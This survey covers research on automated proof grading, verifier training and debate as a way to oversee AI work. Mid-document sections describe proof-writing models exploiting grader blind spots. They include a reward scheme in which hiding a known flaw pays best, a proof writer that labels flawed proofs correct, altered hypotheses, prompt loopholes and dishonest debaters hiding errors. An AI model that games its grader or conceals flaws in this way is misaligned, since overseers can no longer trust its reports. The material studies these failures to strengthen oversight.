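Whoever writes a marking scheme can't list every condition that might matter, because a candidate may use a theorem that isn't in the reference solution. Problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition is an example. The independent random variables X₁, X₂, … each equal 1 with probability p, −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Contestants had to find the values of p for which 0 is a most likely value of a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ for every n and all integers a₁, …, aₙ.

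The answer is p ≤ 1/4. For such p, each Xᵢ has the same distribution as the difference between two independent variables that equal 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, where q(1 − q) = p. The sum then has the same distribution as S − S′, where S and S′ are independent and identically distributed. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no value of this difference is more likely than 0.

A candidate might try log-concavity instead. A distribution on the integers is log-concave if its probabilities satisfy qⱼ² ≥ qⱼ₋₁qⱼ₊₁ for every j and there are no gaps between the possible values. A sum of independent log-concave variables is log-concave, and a symmetric log-concave distribution is highest at 0. Each Xᵢ is log-concave when p ≤ 1/3, so it seems to follow that the distribution of the sum is highest at 0.

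But the theorem has to apply to aᵢXᵢ, not Xᵢ. The variable 2Xᵢ can be 0 or 2 but never 1, so the inequality at j = 1 would require 0 ≥ p(1 − 2p), which is false for any p strictly between 0 and 1/2. The conclusion can then be false too. With p = 0.3, X₁ + X₂ equals 0 with probability 0.34 and 1 with probability 0.24. For X₁ + 2X₂, those probabilities are 0.16 and 0.21, so 0 is no longer the most likely value.

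o3 wrote a proof of this problem that relied on a log-concavity inequality, and Ma and colleagues report what happened when o3 also graded it. Without aids, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the reference solution and marking scheme, it noticed that the inequality "fails when |aᵢ| > 1" and gave it 1 point. This is the clearest published case of an aid helping a grader catch an unmet hypothesis, though it is a single case that Ma and colleagues chose as an illustration.

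A reference solution could help here even without mentioning log-concavity. It gives the answer 1/4, while the log-concavity argument seems to work up to 1/3, so a grader that compares the two has a reason to look for a mistake. The grader loses that reason if the candidate claims the result only for p ≤ 1/4.

Suppose a marking scheme gives three points for counterexamples when p > 1/4 and four for a proof when p ≤ 1/4. A candidate finds correct counterexamples, then uses an invalid log-concavity argument for the rest. The final answer and the conclusion of the invalid step are both correct, and the scheme doesn't mention log-concavity. Ma and colleagues instruct the grader to match a valid alternative method to equivalent checkpoints. To decide whether this method is valid, the grader must, without help, recall the theorem and check whether it applies to 2Xᵢ. A grader that doesn't do this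 will give the proof 7 points instead of 3.

Telling the grader to follow the marking scheme literally doesn't solve the problem. This instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini more accurate on ProofBench but made o3 less accurate. A grader following it would deduct some marks from the log-concavity proof, but just as many from a valid proof that uses a new approach.

### Famous theorems and partial credit

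Common grading instructions cover whether a proof may cite a theorem, which is a separate question from whether the theorem applies. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, a proof may use any theorem that has a Wikipedia article, and a judge should fail it for citing an obscure or nonexistent one. Dominated convergence passes this test even when the proof applies it to the tall spikes. Permission to cite also mattered in Grayzel's study. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 proofs on which the cheap judges and the humans disagreed, its verdicts often depended on a single technical point, such as whether an Olympiad contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

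The usual one-point deduction for a skipped step is reasonable for the powers xⁿ but not for the tall spikes. A grader that classifies both as "missing justification" will deduct one point from each.

Ma and colleagues found this kind of mistake when they inspected 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's scores had differed widely from the experts'. In one, DeepSeek-R1's whole argument depended on the false claim that a certain function is never negative, but ProofGrader treated the error as a gap in the explanation and gave partial credit. In another, Gemini's argument required that certain paths do not cross, which the proof never checked, but ProofGrader rewarded its elaborate framework. Ma and colleagues don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred.

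Partial credit measures progress, so a proof with a fatal error can deserve a high score. In the Olympiad scheme about polynomials, a proof with a flawed final lemma can still score up to 5 out of 7, although the contradiction depends entirely on that lemma. *The Open Proof Corpus* counts a score of 5 as correct, so combining the two conventions would pass a proof that doesn't prove its theorem. Experts who reviewed Ma and colleagues' generated schemes similarly complained that many gave points merely for stating a lemma or formula.

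A grader could avoid this by reporting the points and the validity of the proof separately. The log-concavity proof with correct counterexamples would then get 3 points and be marked invalid. A teacher could use the points, while someone who wants to rely on the theorem would check whether the proof was marked valid.

### Listing each theorem's conditions

Another kind of rubric can be used for any problem. The grader lists each theorem that the proof cites, writes out its conditions and records where the proof establishes each one. For the log-concavity argument, the result might look like this.

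| Condition | Where the proof establishes it | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|---|
| The variables aᵢXᵢ are independent | Follows from the problem statement | Yes |
| Each aᵢXᵢ is log-concave | Nowhere, because the proof checks only Xᵢ | No, it fails when aᵢ = 2 |

The middle column identifies unverified hypotheses and the last column unmet ones, so the verdict should depend mainly on the last column. Naik and colleagues' "Theorem Usage Analysis" prompt bases its verdict on the middle column, while Barkallah and colleagues' instructions base it on the last.

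No published experiment seems to have compared the same grader with and without such a list on proofs with unmet hypotheses. Naik and colleagues tested their theorem prompt only as one of twelve votes. When they combined all the prompts into one long prompt, the merged prompt did about as well as an ordinary grading prompt. This suggests that checking conditions may help little as one item in a long list of instructions and should probably be a separate task.

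Barkallah and colleagues tested their instructions on 16 research proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. A grader given the proof rewritten as blocks found 66% of the errors in a single run, compared with 54% for a grader that read the whole proof. About three-quarters of each grader's objections matched an error the referees had found. But both graders had to check the conditions of every cited result, so the difference reflects the rewriting and not the list. The difference is also only about three errors, and Barkallah and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 were misapplied theorems.

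### Research without a reference solution

The main limitation of reference solutions is that they don't exist for new research. Anyone who has one already has a valid proof of the theorem. Grayzel makes no claim about grading without a reference, and Ma and colleagues say their work does not yet cover research problems.

Reference solutions and marking schemes also seem to matter most on the problems where they are hardest to get. Without them, o3 marked proofs 1.4 points too high on average on problems it couldn't solve well itself. A model could write its own, but on those problems its solution would probably be wrong. It might even rely on the same unmet hypothesis as the proof the model is grading, and comparing the two would then make the bad step look more trustworthy.

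A list of a theorem's conditions is easier to obtain than a reference solution, because it comes from a textbook or an earlier paper and doesn't require solving the new problem. But the grader still has to work out whether each condition holds in a setting that nobody has studied.

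## Experiments on trained graders and reward models

Instructions and marking schemes don't change a model's own ability to check proofs. Several groups have tried to improve that ability by training, and some have then used the trained graders as reward models for systems that write proofs. Training raises overall catch rates, but none of the groups reports a separate rate for unmet hypotheses. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from how the groups built their rewards and labels, because a grader is unlikely to learn to find errors that are labeled correct in its training data.

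### Verdicts, steps and critiques

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. A model writes several responses to the same input, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

Suppose a ten-step proof misapplies dominated convergence to the tall spikes in step 7. With only a whole-proof score, the proof writer learns that something is wrong, but not where. If training rewards only the overall verdict, a grader earns full reward for "invalid" even if it blames step 3. Step scores locate the error at step 7 but don't explain it. In a written critique, the grader can explain that no integrable function dominates the sequence, so the writer knows what to repair. But the grader can also invent a flaw, so someone has to check the critique.

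Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, reward both the step labels and the verdict. For a proof with an error, the grader earns

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where R_c is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Every step after the first error counts as incorrect. If the error is in step 7 and the grader flags only step 10, it earns 0.7 × 1 × ¼ + 0.3 = 0.475. A reward for the verdict alone would have paid it in full.

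Finding the step where a solution goes wrong is harder than noticing that the solution is wrong. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier with a reward that shrinks as the step it marks as the first error gets further from the one experts marked. Without seeing a standard answer, the verifier correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 83.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 71.9% when it also had to identify the exact step of the first error.

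### Conditions that no step mentions

A grader that scores individual steps can score only the steps an author wrote, and authors often don't state the hypothesis that fails. The grader can then mark the error only on the step that draws the theorem's conclusion. That step is worded the same way for the powers xⁿ as for the tall spikes, so a grader that scores steps mainly by their wording will give both the same score.

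*PRMBench* (2025), a test for step-level reward models, has a category called "prerequisite sensitivity" for reasoning that lacks a necessary premise or condition. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran the whole benchmark, four frontier models identified the first error between 47% and 49% of the time. These figures combine all the categories, so the models could be much better or worse at detecting missing conditions.

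Reliable step labels for misapplied theorems are also hard to get. For *LeanPRM*, Claude models wrote proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean. When a line failed to compile, a second model decided whether the fault lay in the mathematics or only in the code, and assigned the failure to a class. One class, "theorem misapplication", covered lemmas applied where their hypotheses do not hold as stated, and made up 9.2% of the flawed proofs. But when Claude Opus 5 read 30 of these steps without seeing the labels, it judged 26 sound. A sound step can fail to compile because the Lean version of a lemma may require a condition in a form that the ordinary argument doesn't need. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the whole class from the training data.

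That removed about 600 proofs, by the paper's totals. If the audit is right, roughly 80 of them contained a real misapplication. The number may be higher, because a language model did the audit and would mark a step as sound if it missed an unmet hypothesis. The data still include one class for missing side conditions and another for unjustified assumptions, though the auditor also judged 13 of 30 steps in the second class to be sound.

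After training on the remaining data, a small Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters) labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model trained on PRM800K, an older set of human labels for short solutions, reached 60.3%. Training it to solve problems instead raised the share it solved from 30.0% to 47.5% but barely changed its labelling accuracy (48.3%).

The four frontier models all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such proof on average. Some of the 26 reflect the labelling rules, such as the rule that an argument which stops early is wrong at its last step, rather than a weakness the models share.

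### A verifier trained in stages

Kong and colleagues measured how much each part of their training contributed. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, added one part at a time, and tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
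| Reward for the reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Harder examples | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight passes that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict mostly made the model stricter. It caught more invalid proofs but also rejected more valid ones.

For the next version, a second model also scored the grader's reasons, using the benchmark's credits of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. This weakens the incentive to reject a proof without identifying a flaw. Suppose the grader assigns probability p to a proof being invalid but can't identify the flaw. If only the verdict counts, answering "invalid" earns p on average and answering "valid" earns 1 − p, so rejecting is better whenever p is above 1/2. If a correct rejection with poor reasons earns only 0.5, rejecting is better only when 0.5p exceeds 1 − p, so p must be above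 2/3. A grader that can identify the failed condition can still earn the full reward. In the experiment, the catch rate rose by 4.8 points and the acceptance rate barely changed.

The harder examples were proofs on which the base model's verdicts had varied. Most of them were invalid, and training on them made the grader reject proofs too often. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples produced the largest gain in balanced F1 of any stage.

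Repaired proofs could be particularly useful for teaching a verifier to check a theorem's conditions. If the original proof applies Dini's theorem on an open interval and the repair moves the argument to a closed one, the two proofs differ in exactly the condition the theorem requires. But strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, rather than experts, checked the repairs. If these models missed an unmet hypothesis in a repaired proof, the verifier learned to accept that error.

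On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh had an acceptance rate of 63.2% and a catch rate of 80.0%, so the trained verifier did better on both. But the test is small. The final rates are consistent with the verifier accepting 27 of 34 valid proofs and rejecting 51 of 60 invalid ones. If so, the gain from rewarding reasons is about three proofs, and the 95% confidence interval for the final catch rate is about 74% to 92%. The verifier may also have trained on other proofs of the same problems, and the pipeline gives it a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem. Kong and colleagues don't break down the trained verifier's misses by type of error.

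### What eight passes missed

The last stage changed both rates far less than eight independent passes would have, since those would have caught nearly every invalid proof and accepted only about 19% of valid ones. A single pass accepted 23% of invalid proofs on average, and all eight passes accepted 15%. About two-thirds of a single pass's misses were therefore proofs that every pass missed, so most of this error was not random. The grader was also consistent on valid proofs. If one pass accepted a valid proof, the other seven nearly always did too.

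Repetition was still worthwhile here, because it removed about a third of the misses and rejected few extra valid proofs.

### Who checks the critique?

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the issues in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it only for the format of its answer and for how close its score came to an expert's. The verifier could therefore earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, they trained a meta-verifier, a model that rates whether the listed issues exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same.

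The meta-verifier both supplied part of the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly. The meta-verifier also checked only the issues that a critique listed and did not search the proof for others. If a critique of the tall-spike proof lists no issues, it contains no false claim for the meta-verifier to penalise. The second model that Kong and colleagues used could penalise such a miss, because it had the expert's account of what was wrong.

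Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, kept the simpler reward for a right-or-wrong verdict. Even random verdicts earn this reward about half the time, so training sometimes reinforced garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. In the runs that collapsed, the output often degraded severely within 5 to 10 training steps of the first signs of collapse. Yang and colleagues added a second model that withholds the reward from repetitive or malformed reasoning. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so fluent reasoning that ignores a hypothesis can still pass.

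Yang and colleagues also found a bias towards acceptance. Early in training, acceptances were much shorter than rejections, which have to explain a flaw. A common training method gives each response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more, and short acceptances were reinforced most strongly. They reduced the effect by mixing this weighting with one that treats all words equally. On their own test set of 238 proofs, 97 of them invalid, their largest verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

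The training labels are a bigger concern for detecting unmet hypotheses. To build most of their training set, Yang and colleagues had three models judge each proof a total of five times and kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each group of proofs and agreed with 94.3% of the labels in the groups that passed. That overall accuracy is good, but if the judges all miss the same kind of error, they will unanimously label a proof containing it "correct". The new verifier will then learn to miss that error too, unless the proof is in the small sample that people check.

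### Training against a grader

When a grader is used as a reward model, the errors it misses also change what the model writing the proofs produces. Suppose 30% of that model's proofs are valid, 60% have errors that the grader detects 90% of the time, and 10% rely on an unmet hypothesis that it never detects. The grader then rejects 54 of every 70 invalid proofs, or 77%.

Discarding the rejected proofs raises the share with the unmet hypothesis from 10% to 22%. Training raises it further, because noticeable errors seldom earn a reward and so become rare. Valid proofs and proofs with the unmet hypothesis earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. If they stay in the ratio 3 to 1, the model ends up producing 75% valid proofs and 25% with the unmet hypothesis. Far more of the proofs are valid than before, but the grader's catch rate falls close to zero because almost all the remaining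 errors are ones it can't detect.

The result is worse on hard problems. If 1% of the model's proofs are valid at the start and 10% have the unmet hypothesis, the same process leaves it writing proofs that the grader accepts, 91% of which are invalid. A catch rate measured on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about proofs from a model trained against the same grader.

Asking the proof writer to report its own errors doesn't solve this. Shao and colleagues found that their proof writer tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on the self-assessment, which had to match the verifier's score and pass a check on its reasons. The table shows the rewards under their formula when the format and the reasons get full marks.

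| Proof | Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, verifier sees the flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, verifier sees the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw increases the writer's reward if the verifier has found the flaw, but reduces it by 0.24 if the verifier has missed it. A writer that detects that its theorem doesn't apply therefore gets the highest reward by not disclosing this, provided that the verifier doesn't notice. Shao and colleagues don't report whether their model learned to do this.

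### Have proof writers exploited their graders?

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the mechanism in a toy task where a language model makes a series of replacements according to a table of rules. An answer is correct only if every replacement is right, but the grader checks only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right earns the same reward as a correct one. The researchers also know which answers are correct, so they can tell whether correct answers become more common as reward rises. Real proof graders check far more than the last step, though.

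*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers medical and scientific questions. Its stronger training grader agreed with a reference panel of judges on 92% of marks before training. As training went on, the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria this grader newly credited in medicine and 19–28% in science. Even this good grader therefore rewarded some false progress throughout training, but the share showed no upward trend.

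A similar effect can occur with proofs even without training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes systems that revise a proof until their own grader finds no more flaws. On 28 of 30 Olympiad-style problems, one earlier system produced a solution that its grader scored 7 out of 7 in five separate calls. Another grader, which had a human reference solution, judged most of these solutions completely wrong. The researchers traced the failure to a loophole in the first grader's prompt. Revision also selects for hidden errors, since the writer fixes the flaws that the grader mentions and has no reason to change the others.

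*QED* describes an exploit in which proof writers changed the problem's hypotheses, by strengthening an assumption or restricting the domain, and then presented the result as the original theorem. For example, a proof about the slow spikes could begin, "Let g be an integrable function that dominates the sequence." Every condition of the dominated convergence theorem then holds by assumption, so a grader that lists the conditions will find that they are all met. To find the error, it has to compare the proof's assumptions with those in the problem.

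Some graders also respond to presentation. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Training against such a grader could encourage a writer to add formulas, although this correlation in existing proofs doesn't prove it would.

Two projects that trained models to write proofs found fewer problems. For *QED-Nano*, an experienced evaluator read a sample of the trained model's proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The evaluator mostly agreed with the automatic grader, which was sometimes slightly generous. They disagreed substantially on only one proof, because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. The automatic grader in this comparison was Gemini 3 Pro, not the smaller GPT-OSS-20B that had supplied the training reward, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether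 the model exploited the grader it was trained with.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained a proof writer against one grader and used GPT-5.5 as a separate evaluator. GPT-5.5's scores rose along with the training reward. The full system then entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own grader and a separate jury of models both estimated the total at about 32, so they gave the two failed proofs about 4 points out of 14 instead of 2.

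Moshkov and colleagues describe this as a shared blind spot. It is mild, since both sets of graders correctly rated the two proofs as far from complete. But an overseer comparing the two model-based scores would have seen close agreement and no sign of the error.

### Keeping the grader ahead of the writer

One response is to retrain the grader on the improved writer's proofs, as Shao and colleagues did over several rounds. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many critiques, and the meta-verifier checked the issues they raised. A proof with enough confirmed critiques got the lowest score given in those critiques, and one with no confirmed issue got a 1. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in quality checks they agreed well with experts.

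This procedure turns errors that the verifier catches occasionally into training examples, which should make it catch them more often. An unmet hypothesis that it never catches gets the label 1, so retraining reinforces the miss. Wu, Kong and colleagues sent experts mainly the solutions on which their verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, but also a small share on which its verdicts were consistent. An expert could find an error that the verifier always misses if that small share included one.

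Another response is to test the doubtful claim separately from the proof. The system in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* turns gaps in a proof into conjectures and gives each one, along with its negation, to a solver that isn't given the proof. For the slow spikes, a conjecture might be "some integrable function dominates this sequence", and the solver could prove that none does. With the same underlying model, the system more than doubled the earlier system's expert-graded score. But that score measures how well the system writes proofs. The method also can't test a condition unless some model has written it down.

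Experts who play no part in the training give a more independent check. Shao and colleagues had experts grade their system's best competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. This is good evidence that heavy checking can work on competition problems, where experts can grade the results. It is weaker evidence for research, where a proof may depend on a theorem that few people know well.

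Developers could also train a grader on matched pairs like those Li and colleagues' counterexamples could supply, since the labels don't depend on a grader noticing the error. If they held out the pairs for some theorems, they could then train a proof writer against the grader and measure the grader's catch rate before and after, on both the held-out pairs and the writer's proofs. If the catch rate fell only on the writer's proofs, that would suggest the writer had learned to produce errors the grader misses.

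## Debate and critique as ways to oversee expert work

A grader working alone has to check every condition of every theorem that a proof cites. In a debate, a second model searches for the conditions that fail. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and that a human then judge which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent wins only if the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

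### One objection at a time

In the Putnam proof that relied on log-concavity, a defender would claim that the theorem covers every term aᵢXᵢ, so 0 is the sum's most likely value. A critic could reply that the theorem doesn't cover 2X₁, which can equal 0 or 2 but never 1. The defender might call the gap harmless, but the definition of log-concavity rules out gaps. The judge can rule for the critic using only that definition and the possible values of 2X₁, without reading the rest of the proof or solving the problem.

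Debate is well suited to detecting unmet hypotheses because the defender's argument needs every condition to hold, so the critic only has to show that one fails. If a proof has 60 conditions, an unaided grader has to check them all, but the judge of a debate may only have to check the one in dispute.

Debate can also separate an unmet hypothesis from an unverified one. Suppose a critic objects that the proof about the powers xⁿ never names a dominating function. The defender names the constant 1, and the judge can see that xⁿ never exceeds it on (0,1). A defender of the proof about the tall spikes has to name a function too. If it names 1/√x, the critic picks n = 100 and x = 1/200, where the spike has height 100 and 1/√x is about 14. If it names 1/x, which lies above every spike, the critic points out that its integral over (0,1) is infinite.

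The slow spikes are harder to judge. The defender can name 1/(x log(1/x)) on (0,1/3), which does lie above all of them, and claim that its integral is finite. The critic correctly says that it is infinite, but a numerical check would give the judge little help, because measuring the area from x = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of x = 10⁻⁶ adds only about 2.8. A judge who knows some calculus can follow the critic's proof, but other judges have to go by which debater sounds more convincing.

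Sometimes a critic has no single step to object to. Suppose a proof makes 60 approximations and then uses a theorem that requires the total error to be less than 1. If each approximation adds an error of 0.02, the total is 1.2 and the theorem doesn't apply, even though every approximation is as accurate as the author says. If the proof states the errors, the critic can add them up. Otherwise, the critic has to derive all 60 and convince the judge of most of them.

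If both debaters miss the compactness requirement in Dini's theorem, it will not come up in the debate. This is most likely when they are copies of the same model.

### What the theory guarantees

In the dispute about the dominating function, the defender claims that there is a function g such that fₙ(x) is at most g(x) for every n and x. The defender chooses g, the critic chooses n and x, and the judge compares fₙ(x) with g(x). (Whether g has a finite integral is a separate dispute.) A claim that alternates many times between "there is" and "for every" becomes a longer game of the same type.

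Irving and colleagues used this idea to relate debate to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. If both sides play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE is thought to include far more problems than those whose answers have a short proof that the judge could check alone.

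The PSPACE result assumes perfect play, which is a large assumption because real debaters are trained models that can only raise the objections they have learned to find. In the conclusion of *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues wrote that the result leaves out many important considerations, and their only experiment used simple images of digits. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether the result shows that people could supervise models on PSPACE problems, and argues that the theory should centre on learning.

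The 2018 result also allowed the honest debater to use exponential computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Roughly, one debater writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for the judge to check, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

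This works if someone can write out the whole argument, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be infeasible. An argument that is short in a form an AI system can follow can be far too long in a form a human can judge. For example, a two-page research proof may cite theorems whose proofs fill a book. One way around this is recursion, in which a debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the debate continues with only one of them. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds of splitting produce a million small claims, of which the judge has to rule on only one.

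### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020) found a weakness in recursion when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. They report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had fixed several other problems with the rules of debate but had no fix for this one.

Suppose a false theorem has a proof with 60 plausible lemmas, exactly one of which is false. The critic knows that the theorem is false but can't tell which lemma is. If it has to attack one, it has a 1 in 60 chance of picking the false one. It could instead say truthfully that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound proof with 60 difficult lemmas. If the judge accepts this complaint, it will have to reject every long proof, but ignoring the complaint means accepting the false one.

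The critic can avoid examining the proof by refuting the theorem directly. In the Putnam problem with p = 0.3, it can compute that X₁ + 2X₂ is more likely to be 1 than 0. But many false statements have no such short refutation, and a proof of a true theorem can also contain a false step.

An unmet hypothesis of a well-known theorem is probably easier to find than most errors, because a critic who remembers the condition knows where to look. A critic is more likely to miss the error when checking the condition requires a long calculation, and more likely still when the proof has dozens of such conditions.

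*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the false lemma. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 60 lemmas a probability of 59/60. On average, one lemma would then be false, so the estimates don't support the theorem. To win, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the error is either.

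An honest estimator with about as much computing power as the prover can win against any incorrect argument. But a prover with a correct argument can win only if the argument is also stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make only a small difference to the conclusion. Long proofs don't look very stable. An estimator with a 1% doubt about each of 60 necessary lemmas may give the whole proof only a 55% chance of being correct. An argument with several separate lines of support would do better, but math papers seldom prove the same theorem in several ways. So the protocol may reject some true theorems as well as false ones.

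### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

The best-known experimental support for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which models debated questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly with debate, compared with 48% without any help. Human judges answered 88% correctly with debate, compared with 60% without any help.

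Debate is often compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. That includes a user who asks the model that wrote a proof whether dominated convergence really applies. Judges in the early experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

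Proof checking is mostly a different situation, because the judge can read the whole proof and may still be unable to tell whether it is right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic as well as on hidden passages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had weak or no effects in those tests when the judge could see all the information. Debate's advantage also shrank in the story experiments when the judge could read the passage, so some of its benefit came from quoting evidence rather than from better reasoning.

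Detecting an unmet hypothesis takes both information and skill. A proof often omits the conditions of a theorem it cites, so a critic who quotes Dini's theorem with the word "compact" gives the judge information, much as a debater does by quoting a story. The judge can look up the theorem to check the quotation, but needs skill to decide whether the condition holds in the new setting.

Giving information to an unskilled judge may achieve little. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither adding a correct solution to the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed this. Although GPT-5 rejected 41 of the flawed proofs, anyone using it to find a valid proof in this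 set would have been misled each time it accepted one.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with judges that could see the whole task. A strong model, the proposer, gave an answer to a competitive programming problem or an abstract puzzle that requires inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and both could argue their case. A weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct, and the researchers used test cases or the hidden solution to establish whether it actually was. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. This baseline is fairer than those in earlier experiments, which required models to defend answers they had judged wrong.

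The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked something out for itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
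| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first one to 7.3 points. In these three pairs, the critic raised the catch rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the acceptance rate roughly unchanged. The gaps in ability were large in the two puzzle pairs. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5%. The critic also helped in the first code pair, which had the smallest gap of all five pairs. There, the judge could solve 65.2% of the problems and the critic 73.7%.

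In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so it had little to contribute. Both judges also checked less after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues say the judges treated the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to show which problem mattered more, and both may be due to the models being weaker.

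Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. A developer could get most of the gain by asking an independent model for one critique. In the code experiments, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of debate.

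The judges that benefited ended up within 3 points of their critic's macro-F1. This is good for a weak judge, but it also suggests the judge rarely catches much that the critic misses. If the critic overlooks a condition, the debate probably won't reveal it.

Code may also be easier to critique than proofs. A critic can name an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge can trace what happens. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is a counterexample that satisfies every condition of a theorem except one, but it shows only that the theorem needs that condition. The critic still has to show that the condition fails where the proof uses the theorem. Elasky and colleagues ran pilot debates on mathematics problems with checkable final answers, but their main results don't include proofs.

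### Why the judge has to check

The chance of catching an unmet hypothesis through critique depends on two models. Let q be the probability that the critic names the failed condition, u the probability that the judge then upholds the objection, and s the probability that the judge finds the error without it. The catch rate is

qu + (1 − q)s.

Suppose the critic names the unmet condition 80% of the time, the judge upholds 90% of these objections, and the judge finds 30% of the errors the critic misses. Together they catch 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the errors.

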